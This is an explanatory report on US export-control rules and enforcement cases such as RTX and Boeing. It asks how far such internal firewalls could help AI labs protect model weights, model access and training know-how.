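# Whether internal firewalls can keep AI model weights and sensitive capabilities inside an organization

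## What internal firewalls are and the law that made companies build them

An internal firewall is the set of rules, computer controls and physical barriers that keep some people in an organization from information that their colleagues may use. For example, two engineers at an American company that makes parts for military aircraft might share an office and a network drive that holds a drawing of a turbine blade. One engineer was born in Ohio and may open the drawing. The other grew up in Shanghai, later became a British citizen and now works in the United States on a temporary visa, so she may open it only if the US government has given the company permission. If her colleague shows her the drawing on his screen and explains it, the company has exported it, even if it never leaves their office.

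Companies in defence, aerospace and semiconductors have had to build barriers for situations like this one for decades. AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, now have a problem that looks similar. They hold files and know-how that could do serious harm in the wrong hands, and many of their employees work within reach of them. It is unclear how much the older industries' experience helps, and it makes sense to begin with the law that required them to build the barriers.

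### Deemed exports

Lawyers call what happened in that office a *deemed export*, which is the release of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States. The law treats the release as an export to that person's country. According to the New Mexico Consortium's *Deemed Export* page, showing infrared camera technology to a Chinese national in the United States may count as sending it to China.

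The rule is in two sets of regulations. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), run by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), cover goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), run by the State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls, cover military items.

A *foreign person* is, broadly, anyone who is not a US citizen, a permanent resident or a protected refugee or asylee. BIS's *Deemed Export FAQs* list tourists, students, sailors, airline staff and diplomats as examples. A Chinese citizen with a green card is not a foreign person, and may look at the turbine drawing as freely as a US citizen.

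The ITAR call the information they control *technical data*. The eCFR's *§ 120.33 Technical data* defines this as information needed to design, make, operate, repair or modify a military item, in forms such as blueprints, photographs, plans and instructions, together with software directly related to the item. The definition excludes general principles taught in schools and universities, and anything in the public domain. The EAR use the term "technology" instead, and exclude published information and the results of "fundamental research", meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share and on which they have accepted no secrecy restrictions. Much technology under the EAR needs no licence. A company has to apply for one only if it plans to release controlled technology to a foreign person and sending the same technology to that person's country would require a licence.

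So the barrier in the shared office depends on what the drawing shows and which country the engineer belongs to. The EAR and the ITAR determine that country differently. For the EAR, BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) uses only a person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. For the engineer from Shanghai that is Britain, so the company needs an EAR licence only if it would need one to send the technology to Britain. Where someone's status is unclear, BIS will look at which country they have stronger family, professional and financial ties to. The ITAR counts every country where the engineer holds or has ever held citizenship, so a release to her is an export to both Britain and China.

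The difference is deliberate. When the State Department rewrote its definitions in the Federal Register (2016), a commenter asked it to count only the latest citizenship, as BIS does. The department refused because, it said, the ITAR should have "higher walls around fewer, more sensitive items". The State Department (2022) later proposed a compromise that would count only the citizenships and residencies a person currently holds. The proposal seems not to have been adopted, since the copy of the regulation that the website CustomsMobile checked in May 2025 still has the old wording, as do Boston College's *Key Definitions*.

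A company that seeks approval under the ITAR for someone who holds or has held a Chinese passport should expect a refusal. China is on the ITAR's list of countries subject to a "policy of denial", alongside Iran, North Korea and a handful of others, in the text that FindLaw reproduces. (The State Department issued a rule on 18 September 2026 to clarify the denial provisions, according to CM Trade Law, a law-firm blog.) By contrast, BIS's policy is to approve an application if there is no unacceptable risk of diversion to unauthorized users and the company accepts the conditions, according to its *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons (Deemed Exports/Reexports)* (2024). BIS also weighs its licensing policy for the technology in question, so a Chinese engineer may get a licence for one kind of chip technology and not for another.

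### What counts as a release

If an employee who isn't cleared to see a controlled drawing walks past while it is on a colleague's screen, the company has not necessarily broken the law. Both the BIS and State Department export rules define a release as an inspection that reveals the controlled information, or a spoken or written exchange of it. BIS (2016) explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily enough, and that "theoretical or potential access" is not a release because nobody has yet learned anything. Commenters asked the State Department to require a "close examination" that must "actually reveal" the data. It declined because some military items may reveal their technical data without close examination, but it agreed that revealing only plain attributes such as size or weight does not count.

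The gap is narrower than the dispute over wording suggests, because even under the ITAR a glance must reveal technical data to count as a release. A glance at a dense drawing from four metres away probably reveals none, but a single legible line giving the alloy and the casting temperature might reveal some.

The same logic applies to computer access. In the State Department's view, giving a foreign person physical access to technical data is not yet an export. It becomes one when that person views the data as a result, and whoever gave the access is the exporter and is responsible for it. The rules are stricter about passwords and decryption keys. Under CustomsMobile's *§ 120.56*, using such "access information" to let a foreign person view technical data unencrypted is a release of that data, and the EAR have a parallel provision in BIS's *§ 734.15 Release*. A company that finds a folder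 open to the wrong people may therefore have broken no rules or many. To find out, it has to determine who opened what, which may be impossible if it kept no logs.

The EAR and the State Department's rules also treat compiled software differently, which will matter for AI. The EAR's deemed-export rule covers technology and source code, the form of a program that people write and read, but not object code, the compiled form that a machine runs. A foreign employee may therefore use a compiled program even if she may not read its source code. The State Department rejected a request for the same exception, reasoning that the items remaining on its list give the United States a critical military or intelligence advantage.

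### Licences and control plans

Employers must address these rules when they petition for an H-1B visa, the common one for skilled workers. The company must attest on the form either that it needs no licence to release controlled technology to the worker or that it will get one before giving access, according to Upadhyay (2026) in *Foreign Talent, Domestic Risk*, an alert for employers from the law firm Buchalter. Upadhyay puts the maximum civil fine per violation at roughly $374,000 or more under the EAR and over $1.2 million under the ITAR, and the maximum prison term for wilful violations at 20 years.

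A licence covers one named person. To apply, the company sends BIS the person's passport and visa, a résumé with any gaps explained, details of her military service, and a letter specifying exactly which technology she will see and for what work. If BIS approves, she signs a statement that she understands the conditions, and the company reports every year on whether her visa or her job has changed.

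The conditions can be very specific. Sample terms in BIS's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Nationals*, since superseded, limited a foreign employee to the minimum technology that the job required. Chip designers could receive only as much manufacturing know-how as they needed to coordinate circuit layout with the process engineers. The terms also barred them from "neutral network technology", almost certainly a misprint for "neural". Such a firewall limits what two colleagues who have to cooperate can tell each other, rather than just separating departments, and somebody has to notice when their conversation crosses it.

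A *technology control plan* is supposed to make this work. It is a company's written procedures for who may access controlled technology and how the company keeps everyone else from it. BIS looks for six elements in a plan.

- **Management commitment.** Senior people put their names to the plan and give someone the authority and the budget to enforce it, including against a project that is running late. BIS's *Export Compliance Guidelines*, which cover compliance in general, put this first as well.
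- **Physical security plan.** Locks, badges, visitor rules and separate rooms belong here. Our two engineers' shared office would be the first thing to go, or at least the angle of his screen.
- **Information security plan.** The company decides which accounts can open which folders, what to encrypt and what to log. The turbine drawing should never have been on a drive that both of them could read.
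- **Personnel screening procedures.** The company has to learn each person's citizenships and immigration status before giving access, and sometimes the person's employer too. In one of BIS's examples, an Indian national on sabbatical from an organization on the Entity List, a US list of restricted foreign parties, wants to join an American firm's executive training program. The firm needs a licence even for technology that India could otherwise receive freely, because telling the visitor counts as telling the employer. For an Indian recruit who used to work at such an organization and has left, it needs one only if the technology would require a licence for India anyway.
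- **Training and awareness program.** No file permission will stop the man from Ohio from explaining the drawing over lunch. He has to know that he may not.
- **Self-evaluation program.** The company checks whether people follow the plan, ideally before a regulator does.

A company has a lot of freedom in what it writes under these headings. The ITAR are even vaguer, "largely silent" on the exact security measures according to the University of South Alabama's guide to best practice. Plans in use tend to add more detail. The University of Pittsburgh, for instance, requires its full plans to record every participant's nationality and to set out security measures for the period after a project ends, when the files remain after people have moved on.

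A control plan describes what a company does, but gives little indication of how strong an attack its security would survive. The research organization RAND devised a scale for AI models that rates security by the attacks it can withstand, from SL1, which stops amateurs, to SL5, which could stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. A company could implement all six of BIS's elements well and still rank near the bottom of that scale.

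### What an AI lab may want to contain

*Model weights* are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. A large model has hundreds of billions of them or more, and running it means combining them with the user's input through long chains of multiplication and addition. Nearly everything the lab spends on computing, data and research goes into producing these numbers. Yet a trillion weights, at one byte each, take up only a terabyte and fit on a pocket-sized drive.

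Anyone who has the weights file can run the model without the lab's safeguards. The lab's filters, monitoring and power to close accounts work only on its own servers, and the holder can train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. Copying leaves the original in place, so there is no missing file to alert the lab. The lab also can't get the file back, because the holder can make more copies and run them without any connection to the lab. A stolen turbine drawing can't be recovered either, but the thief still needs the alloy, the furnaces and people who know how to cast a blade. Someone with stolen weights needs ordinary commercial computers, though the largest models require many of them.

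Containing the *use of powerful models* is a separate problem from containing their weights. An employee who sends requests to a model on the lab's servers never touches the weights, and the lab can log, limit or cut off those requests. The lab may still want to restrict use, because an unreleased model, or a version with fewer safeguards, might help someone break into computer systems or make a weapon. Export law gives limited guidance here. The EAR control goods, software and technology but, with narrow exceptions, not services as such, as BIS confirmed in its 2016 rule. Asking a model questions looks much like using a service. Some answers might contain controlled technology, but it is hard to describe access to the model as a release of anything in particular.

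Labs also have *algorithmic insights*, the methods and design know-how that improve AI systems, held in code, in documents and in people's heads. The old law was written with this kind of knowledge in mind. BIS justifies its review of foreign employees by saying that there is "no more effective way" of disclosing design know-how than working side by side in a laboratory or on a production floor. Upadhyay includes algorithmic architectures and "certain AI model training parameters" in the information that may now need a licence. Know-how is also the hardest of these assets to wall off, because researchers make progress by telling one another what worked, and stopping them from talking slows research. Locking up the weights slows it much less, since many people need to run experiments on the file but few need to copy it.

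### How things get out

Any of these assets can leave by mistake, as when an engineer saves a file to the wrong folder or an administrator adds the wrong group to a permission list. An insider with legitimate access can also deliberately copy the weights or take the methods to a competitor. And an outsider can use a stolen password or hijacked laptop to gain an insider's access, so that the computer system treats the intruder as a trusted member of staff.

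A measure that closes one of these routes may do nothing for the others. Training prevents many mistakes but doesn't stop deliberate theft. Screening may catch an unsuitable recruit, but it doesn't stop someone from using a password stolen from an employee who passed. Export law relies heavily on nationality, which is a poor predictor of who will steal, and a person of any citizenship can lose a laptop. Khawam and Schnabel (2026) argue in *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* that AI labs should vet people by risk, so that they can protect national security and still hire the best researchers from abroad.

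The deemed-export rule mostly requires companies to be careful, though export law also takes intent into account. BIS wants the résumé and the military history because it worries about diversion, and the long prison terms are for people who knowingly break the rules. After the State Department proposed its new definition of an export in 2015, several commenters complained that people could break the ITAR by accident, by sharing information they did not believe was technical data. The department rejected the complaint in its 2016 rule. A company can therefore break the law repeatedly without anyone meaning to, and a control plan is mainly meant to make that less likely.

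AI labs have careless moments too, and for those the older industries' experience should transfer fairly directly. But labs most fear theft by someone who knows about the barrier and is trying to get past it. If a company's firewall let a drawing through when nobody was trying to take it, a similar firewall at a lab would probably not stop a spy. We learn much less from a firewall that held, because perhaps nobody tried to get past it. So we have to argue separately, for weights, for the use of models and for know-how, which of the older industries' methods would still work against someone trying to defeat them.

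## What the enforcement record contains and how far it counts as evidence

American regulators have penalized some of the country's largest defence companies for letting controlled data reach the wrong employees. The public settlement papers describe failed barriers in more detail than a company would normally volunteer. But most of the cases exist only because a company looked for its own violations and reported them, so they are an unusual sample.

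### How a failure becomes a case

Precision Castparts, a maker of metal parts with more than 60 subsidiaries, acquired Mold Masters and then reviewed its compliance with export rules. According to JD Supra's *DDTC Fines Precision Castparts Corp. $3 Million for AECA and ITAR Violations*, the reviewers found that Mold Masters lacked adequate controls to keep military technical data from its foreign employees. The data concerned tools and wax patterns for casting turbine blades.

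A company that finds a problem has to decide whether to tell the regulator. Voluntary disclosure usually lowers the penalty, but it may reveal a problem the regulator would never have heard about. Precision Castparts chose to disclose. Boeing made 24 voluntary disclosures between December 2017 and September 2022, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Proposed Charging Letter* to the company.

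A charging letter is the regulator's statement of the violations, and "proposed" means that the department had not yet served it. Once the department serves the letter, the company has 30 days to answer, and the department may treat silence as an admission. The company can demand a hearing before an administrative law judge. The department can set the maximum fine at twice the value of the transaction instead of using the usual maximum per violation. Boeing settled instead through a *consent agreement*, which sets the penalty and the corrective measures. The U.S. Department of State (2024) announced a $51 million penalty and suspended $24 million of it on condition that Boeing spend that amount on compliance.

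The department publishes its consent agreements and accompanying documents, according to the database OpenSanctions. The public therefore gets the government's account, which is based largely on what the company told it, and no judge has heard evidence from either side.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) handles many matters without an enforcement action. In fiscal year 2025 it completed 53 administrative enforcement actions and sent 455 warning letters, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. BIS names the parties to the enforcement actions but gives only a total for the letters. If a letter went to a company whose engineer had opened a drawing they weren't authorized to see, outsiders can't learn from the case.

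### The main cases

The largest penalty was $200 million, in a settlement between the U.S. Department of State (2024) and the aerospace and defence group RTX over 750 violations. According to JD Supra, some of these began when staff at RTX's subsidiary Collins Aerospace misread the rules on what the ITAR cover and released controlled data to foreign colleagues. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg summarized two smaller settlements, one of $20 million with the 3D printer maker 3D Systems (*Company to pay $20 million to settle export violation charges*) and one of $3 million with Precision Castparts (*$3 million penalty remedial actions required for export violations*).

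The best count for BIS is old. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the deemed-export investigations that ended in penalties between fiscal years 2004 and 2009. Its report, *Export Controls* (2011), gives totals without naming the companies.

| Year | Company | Agency | What failed | Violations | Penalty | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
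| 2004–2009 | 14 US companies | BIS | Companies gave foreign nationals controlled technology without a licence | 16 investigations with penalties | About $2.3 million in fines | GAO |
| 2023 | 3D Systems | State | Technical data reached foreign employees, and also went to China and Germany | – | $20 million | Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg |
| 2024 | Boeing | State | Foreign employees and contractors downloaded files from a company library or received them from colleagues | 199, of which 127 concern employees and contractors | $51 million | U.S. Department of State |
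| 2024 | RTX | State | Staff misclassified military data and released it to foreign colleagues | 750 of all kinds | $200 million | U.S. Department of State |
| 2024 | Precision Castparts | State | A newly acquired subsidiary had too few controls on foreign employees' access | 24 | $3 million | Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg |

RTX's 750 violations include cases in which employees carried military items by hand into prohibited countries, so only some of them concern what colleagues could see. Foreign employees' access was also the subject of regulators' settlements with General Motors and General Dynamics in 2004, the equipment maker Intevac in 2014, Microwave Engineering in 2016 and the thermal-camera maker FLIR in 2018.

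In April 2026, GE Aerospace agreed to pay $36 million in the State Department's first public settlement since 2024, according to Lexology's *GE Aerospace to pay $36m for alleged US export breaches* (2026). GE had reported 116 violations, including sending a Chinese supplier data on a military jet engine. In August, BAE Systems' US subsidiary agreed to pay the same amount for 104 violations, including 38 exports of technical data to China, according to Lester (2026), in *BAE Systems’ US subsidiary agrees $36 million ITAR settlement*. Both cases mainly concern data that left the company, so they provide less evidence about firewalls between colleagues.

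### What the auditors found

A company can also break the rules without reporting itself or getting caught. Between 2002 and 2011, federal auditors repeatedly examined whether the government would notice such violations and usually found that it would not.

In fiscal year 2001 the Commerce Department approved 822 deemed-export applications and rejected 3, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002). With so few rejections, protection depended on the security conditions in the licences, but Commerce had no effective way to check whether companies followed them. Officials said their staff lacked the expertise to tell whether a foreign engineer had helped design a chip above the permitted threshold, and could not monitor what the engineer discussed with colleagues. Commerce said it monitored compliance, but GAO found that it only checked whether companies had sent in their paperwork. Defense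 Department officials said the conditions were critical to their willingness to accept many of the applications.

Commerce also had to find the companies that should have applied and hadn't. In 2001 it screened tens of thousands of visa applications and referred 160 possible cases to its field offices, but it had no system for tracking what happened to those cases. It did not screen about 15,000 people from countries of concern who were already in the United States and changed their immigration status to take jobs that might involve controlled technology.

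Two years later, the Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Deemed Export Controls May Not Stop the Transfer of Sensitive Technology* (2004) found that BIS still made no on-site checks of licence holders. The auditors also found a controlled machine tool in a government laboratory that hosted about 45 foreign guest researchers, and could not establish which of them had access to the machine or its manual.

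The rules didn't make clear what counted as a violation. They covered technology for the "use" of such equipment, defined as operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul "and" refurbishing. Some senior BIS officials took the "and" to mean that all six had to happen, in which case hardly anyone's work with a machine would count as "use". Confusion could also make people too careful. GAO found in 2011 that the National Institutes of Health had applied for 37 deemed-export licences on Commerce's guidance, and that Commerce spent 17 months processing them before advising NIH that it no longer needed to apply.

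The State Department relied even more on companies' honesty. It did not audit compliance and depended on voluntary disclosures and companies' own audits, according to the Offices of Inspector General's *Interagency Review of Foreign National Access to Export-Controlled Technology* (2004). The review also found that four companies had filed more than 60 percent of the 846 deemed-export applications that BIS received in fiscal year 2003. Unless those four employed most of the foreign engineers in America who needed a licence, many other companies weren't applying.

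GAO tried to measure that gap in its 2011 audit. Over six years, the government approved about 1.05 million skilled-worker visas in high-technology fields for people from 13 countries of concern. Over the same period, Commerce licensed about 3,200 people from those countries to receive controlled technology, or roughly one for every 330 visas. The ratio is alarming but hard to interpret, because many visa holders will have worked on nothing that needed a licence. Commerce agreed to GAO's request to work out how many should have had one, which would have been far better evidence of the gap than any list of settlements.

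By then Commerce was checking less. It screened 150 overseas visa applications in 2009, down from 54,000 in 2001, and referred one to a field office. Officials said that working from leads produced better investigations, but gave GAO no documents to support this. Commerce did not set up a program to monitor licence conditions until 2006, and dropped it after 2007, citing its budget and other priorities.

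The auditors wanted tighter controls, but more checking costs money. The Deemed Export Advisory Committee, a panel formed to review the policy, reported in 2007 that the controls can significantly strengthen national security. GAO, citing the panel's work, noted that they can also add costs that overseas competitors don't face.

One audit counted the sites where auditors found no leak as well as those where they found one. The Department of Defense Office of the Inspector General's *Export-Controlled Technology at Contractor, University, and Federally Funded Research and Development Center* (2004) reports on visits to 11 contractors, 6 universities and 3 federally funded research centres. At least three of the 20 had given foreign nationals unauthorized access to controlled technology. Fifteen relied on their contracts to determine whether the work was controlled, but only eight of 31 contracts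 that involved controlled technology mentioned export law.

The auditors also compared sites that had government clearance for classified work with sites that did not. Of the 14 cleared sites, ten had a technology control plan and 13 had physical access controls. Of the six uncleared sites, one had a plan and none had physical controls. Unauthorized releases had occurred at two of the four uncleared contractors, and neither company knew what the export rules required. The auditors reported no such releases at the seven cleared contractors. Cleared sites must undergo regular government security reviews, so this is some evidence that outside inspection helps. But the groups were small, and the firms probably differed in other ways.

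### Why there is no failure rate

The Department of Defense Office of the Inspector General warned that its result of three out of 20 doesn't generalize, because its auditors had picked the sites by judgement. The result therefore can't support an estimate that about 15 percent of internal firewalls leak. Three was also a minimum, since a visiting auditor can miss a release that left no trace.

The settlements are much worse for this purpose, because nobody knows how many companies looked for failures. Suppose that 1,000 companies have internal firewalls, and ten of them report a serious breach and settle. Those same ten settlements would mean a failure rate of 1 percent if all 1,000 companies had searched thoroughly, but 20 percent if only 50 had searched and those 50 were typical.

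The companies that search for their own violations are probably not typical. Boeing, RTX, Precision Castparts and GE disclosed all their violations voluntarily, and BAE's US subsidiary disclosed all but one, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *$36 million penalty for export violations* (2026). These are big companies with compliance departments. The two contractors that didn't know the rules could hardly have reported themselves, and a search of the settlements would have found no violations by them.

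Regulators sometimes find cases themselves. The State Department identified the violations behind an earlier $79 million settlement with BAE Systems while reviewing the company's compliance, according to RTTNews' *BAE Systems fined 79 million for violation of US defense rules*. But it began that review only after BAE's criminal conviction in 2010.

The number of cases each year doesn't indicate whether barriers are improving either. The Bureau of Industry and Security imposed about $324 million in civil and criminal penalties in 2025, up from about $16 million in 2024. Yet none of the administrative cases it lists from November 2024 to September 2025 is about a company's own foreign staff. They concern matters such as silicon wafers sent to a restricted Chinese company and airliners flown to Russia. Companies may have become very good at controlling what their engineers see, but it is more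 likely that investigators were working on other kinds of violations.

Counting violations within a case doesn't help much, because the U.S. Department of State counts them in different ways. Of the 127 Boeing charges that concern employees and contractors, 105 come from a single document library, where the department counted each time someone downloaded controlled files. When Boeing sent two documents about the new Air Force One to five engineers in India, the department charged five violations, one per engineer. When three subcontractors gave classified data to one Australian contract worker over almost two years, it charged one violation.

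Some of Boeing's numbers are estimates, because several of its disclosures were only summaries. The department also wrote that it would have charged more violations or proposed a higher penalty if not for mitigating factors such as Boeing's cooperation. So the counts of 750 violations at RTX and 199 at Boeing don't show that RTX's barriers were nearly four times as bad.

We can learn little more from the fines. The five State Department settlements from 2024 and 2026 range from about $125,000 per violation for Precision Castparts to about $350,000 for BAE. But the totals cover very different conduct, and the department suspended much of the money.

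A violation does not prove that harm occurred. In Boeing's case, government reviewers examined the files and concluded that certain exports to China had harmed national security and that one to Russia had created the potential for harm, but they made no such finding about most of the other charges. The employees in the Precision Castparts case came from Bhutan, Burundi, El Salvador, Honduras, Mexico and Peru, which sounds more like an ordinary factory workforce than a foreign intelligence operation.

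### What the cases can still support

None of this matters much for learning how barriers fail. One well-documented case shows that a kind of failure can happen, and companies have little reason to invent violations for which they will be penalized. Similar faults at unrelated companies are also hard to blame on one careless manager.

Several faults recur. Staff at both RTX and Boeing misclassified controlled items, so the barrier was in the wrong place from the start. Precision Castparts and RTX also took on problems through acquisitions. Export Compliance Daily's *RTX to Pay Record $200M to Settle Alleged Defense Export Control Violations* attributes most of RTX's violations to "historical systemic failures" at a company it had bought. Corrective measures can also fail. After the Air Force One documents reached India in October 2019, Boeing promised training and revised procedures. Ten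 months later, an employee forwarded an email with more controlled documents about the same aircraft to two engineers at the same centre.

A barrier can stay broken for years, even at a company with lawyers, compliance staff and a lot to lose. Foreign staff downloaded files from Boeing's library from 2013 to 2018, and the releases at Collins Aerospace ran from 2014 to 2023. We can't conclude that a typical failure lasts that long, because long leaks are probably over-represented in the record. People have more chances to notice them, and regulators have more violations to charge. Still, an AI lab has no obvious reason to expect shorter leaks, especially if it grows quickly and keeps reorganizing its teams.

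The settlements are weakest as evidence about deliberate theft. They do contain some deliberate wrongdoing. Three of the 16 BIS investigations that GAO counted were criminal, and a trade compliance specialist at a Boeing subsidiary, who was supposed to help operate the barrier, fabricated five export licences. But a company can only disclose what it has noticed, and a competent thief tries to avoid being noticed. In 2005 the head of the US counterintelligence office testified that the government had limited insight into foreign intelligence operations in the country and, by GAO's account, little knowledge of when people who ostensibly came for legitimate business might have other aims. An AI lab therefore can't take the scarcity of spies in these settlements as a sign that firewalls like Boeing's would stop them.

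## Deciding what has to be kept behind the barrier

A firewall protects only what someone has marked for protection. If an engineer files a drawing for a fighter jet as an ordinary commercial drawing, passwords and locked rooms won't stop the wrong people from seeing it, and the access logs will look normal. In its *Form 8-K* (2024), a notice to investors, RTX traced most of its disclosed violations to "historical jurisdiction and classification errors". Jurisdiction means which agency's rules cover an item, and classification means which entry on that agency's list it falls under.

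### How RTX's military parts got commercial labels

The US Munitions List, which sets out what the ITAR cover, lists some items by name and also includes parts "specially designed" for them. The firearms category in the eCFR, for instance, lists magazines that hold more than 50 rounds, and also includes any part specially designed for certain other weapons, along with the technical data directly related to it. A military aircraft has many thousands of parts, and the government hasn't ruled on most of them individually, so the manufacturer's own staff have to decide which ones are specially designed.

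The test for whether a part is "specially designed" is in § 120.41 of the ITAR and has two halves. The first covers nearly everything, because a part for use in or with a listed military item counts as specially designed. The second makes exceptions for some of those parts. The relevant one, paragraph (b)(3), exempts a part if it has the same function and performance, and the same or equivalent form and fit, as a part in an unlisted product that is or was in production.

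An airliner and a fighter might each use a metal bracket to hold a display. If the two brackets are the same, the fighter's bracket falls under the looser EAR. If an engineer strengthens the fighter's bracket to survive harder turns, its performance differs and it stays under the ITAR. The right label can therefore depend on a single design change that the person filling in the form may not know about.

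This question must have come up constantly at Rockwell Collins, the avionics maker that became part of Collins Aerospace. Much of Collins's business is in commercial aviation, and many of the same products go into military aircraft, according to an Asia Times opinion piece on the case. Staff got the answer wrong for years. In its charging letter, quoted by the trade newsletter WTTL in *RTX*, the State Department blamed a "historical misinterpretation" and "general misunderstanding" of the test. In one series of cases, according to JD Supra, employees relied on a 2015 memo about someday using certain military circuit cards in commercial radios. Nobody ever made the commercial version, and planning to make it doesn't count as production.

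Staff misread the test, so they handled the data under the EAR. They classified about 45 types of printed wiring board as EAR99, the category for goods that the Commerce Department regulates but doesn't list. Such goods can usually be exported without a licence. Collins then sent the technical data to Chinese suppliers, who built thousands of the boards. The boards were installed in aircraft including Air Force One, the B-52 bomber and the F-16 fighter, and Collins didn't tell its customers where they came from until months or years later.

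The same mistake also let restricted data pass between colleagues. In Cedar Rapids, Iowa, Collins released data on the E-3 Sentry, a military radar plane, to Chinese staff. In 2018, someone misclassified the aluminium housing of a display for the F-22 fighter, and in January 2023 data on it reached Chinese employees at the company's Shanghai site. Collins also sent that data to four outside entities in China when it asked for price quotes. The person who shared the file in 2023 may have followed every procedure correctly, because the housing had already been misclassified.

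A wrong label also makes violations harder to find afterwards. RTX acknowledged that in several cases it hadn't kept complete records, because staff thought the EAR applied. According to the charging letter, as quoted in Radical Compliance's *RTX Settles Huge Export Controls Mess* (2024), the State Department concluded that there might be other undisclosed violations. So the mislabeling that led to many of the 750 violations in the settlement may also have hidden others.

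United Technologies, which bought Rockwell Collins in 2018, could also have caught the problem. It had received a charging letter in 2012 for failing to establish which rules covered its own products. Radical Compliance asks how it missed the same fault in a company it was buying. One explanation is that United Technologies hadn't fully fixed the fault in its own process. Until 2017, its written instructions for classifying products didn't explain how to apply the (b)(3) exception.

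Raytheon, the other half of the merger that created RTX, also misapplied the exception. Its engineers had no specific guidance on specially designed hardware until May 2018. They also overlooked the "see-through rule", under which a controlled component stays controlled inside a larger product. According to the charging letter that WTTL quotes, managers in the trade department, including its leaders, knew that the missile division was misapplying the exception and did not take appropriate measures. Training wouldn't have solved that, because the people in charge of the labels already knew about the problem.

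Boeing's staff also misclassified controlled parts. Few people have both the legal and the engineering knowledge needed to apply the test, and every later check relies on the initial classification.

### The export category for model weights

In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) created category 4E091, an official label for the weights of certain advanced models. The label lasted less than two years, and the government never enforced it. The bureau chose to control weights because the basic designs of models and their supporting code are often public, or easier to reverse-engineer than new weights are to train.

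The category covered the weights of a model trained with 10^26 or more arithmetic operations, such as multiplications. A computer doing a billion billion operations a second would need about three years to do that many. The count included the initial training and any later training, according to *The Parting Blow*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff. A company needed a licence to send such weights to any country. The government would presume approval for a group of allied countries and denial for everywhere else.

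Perkins Coie, another law firm, listed several exclusions from the category. It left out open-weight models, whose developers have published the weights for anyone to download. Including them would have achieved little because, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, developers lose control of weights once they publish them. The category also left out any closed model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best open-weight model. The threshold would therefore have risen whenever a developer published a better open-weight model.

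A lab might also take an open-weight model, train it further and keep the result private. The category covered that result only if the extra training took more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations or more than 25 percent of the total, whichever was higher. Suppose the open model took 3 × 10^26 operations and the lab added 5 × 10^25. The total would be 3.5 × 10^26, and the threshold would be a quarter of that, or 8.75 × 10^25. The lab's addition is below the threshold, so the control would not have covered the new model, even if the extra training made it much better at breaking into computers.

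The control on weights, the one export rule written specifically for them, did not apply to deemed exports to certain permanent employees either, so it would not have required any barrier inside the lab for those people. It mainly governed where a company stored its weights and whom it sent them to.

Labs had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but two days before the deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule. The rule remained legally in effect, as GAO confirmed a year later in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded most of it on 19 November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rescission also removed 4E091, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

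Unpublished weights now most likely fall into EAR99, the category in which Collins staff wrongly put their wiring boards. For weights, that classification would be legally correct, but it would be a serious mistake for a lab to use it to decide how carefully to handle the file.

Even if the government had kept the category, a lab couldn't have used it as its list of what to protect, because the threshold measures how much computation went into training a model, not what someone could do with the weights. For example, a copy of the weights saved 95 percent of the way through a training run of 1.05 × 10^26 operations has had just under 10^26, so it falls below the threshold, although it may work almost as well as the finished model.

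### What a lab has to list

Developing a model produces many files besides the final weights. Training runs for weeks or months, and the lab's code regularly saves a *checkpoint*, a full copy of the weights so far, so that a crash doesn't destroy all the work. Researchers then *fine-tune* copies of the final weights, training them a little more for a particular purpose. Safety testers, for example, may want a version that never refuses a request, so that they can find out the worst it could do. Another team may *distil* the model by training a smaller one to imitate its answers. Throughout this process, staff write up evaluation results about what the model can do and where its safeguards fail.

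For each of these, it helps to ask whether the lab can label it when it is created, and who would notice if the label were missing.

| Asset | Can the lab label it when it is created? | Who would notice a missing label? |
|---|---|---|
| Final weights | Yes. There are few of them and the lab plans for each one | The team that loads the model onto the lab's servers |
| Checkpoints | Yes, if the training program adds the label every time it saves | Storage administrators, if they ask what is filling the disks |
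| Fine-tuned copies | Yes, if each copy automatically takes its parent's label | Probably only the researcher who made the copy |
| Distilled copies | Only if the lab records which model supplied the training answers | Almost nobody |
| Versions without safeguards | Yes, but someone has to give them a stricter label than the parent's | The safety testers who asked for them |
| Training code | In part. The lab can label a whole code library, but not every line that people copy out of it | A colleague who reviews the code |
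| Evaluation results | Only if the author stops to think about it | A reader who happens to know what is sensitive |

The final weights are the easiest case, and a lab that protects only those leaves many other files unprotected. Fine-tuned copies are manageable because their weights stay close to the parent model's. A lab could catch many unlabelled copies by scanning its storage for large files and comparing a sample of the numbers in each with those of known models, which is simpler than any check available for aircraft drawings.

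The scan wouldn't find a distilled copy, because the copy's weights come from a fresh training run, it may be a tenth of the size, and no one can tell from the weights which model it was distilled from. Yet it may have much of the larger model's skill at a dangerous task. The lab can label such copies reliably only by tracking training data, so that any model trained on examples from a restricted model starts out restricted too.

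A version of a model without safeguards needs a more restrictive label than its parent. Suppose that a lab has released a model to the public through its website and lets all its staff use it. A tester trains a copy to stop refusing requests. If the system gives the copy the parent's label, "all staff", every employee can ask it for things that the public version would refuse to discuss. Either a person or the tool that removes the safeguards has to raise the label.

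Training code and evaluation results are closest to the old problem of drawings. The Bureau of Industry and Security left code out of 4E091 because so much of it is public, but a competitor would want a lab's unpublished methods. A code library might contain 10,000 lines of routine file handling and 40 lines that make training twice as efficient. If the lab restricts the whole library, people who need the file handling will ask for access or write their own. Otherwise, someone has to recognize the 40 lines. An equivalent of the see-through rule would help by keeping a library that contains a restricted method restricted until someone takes the method out.

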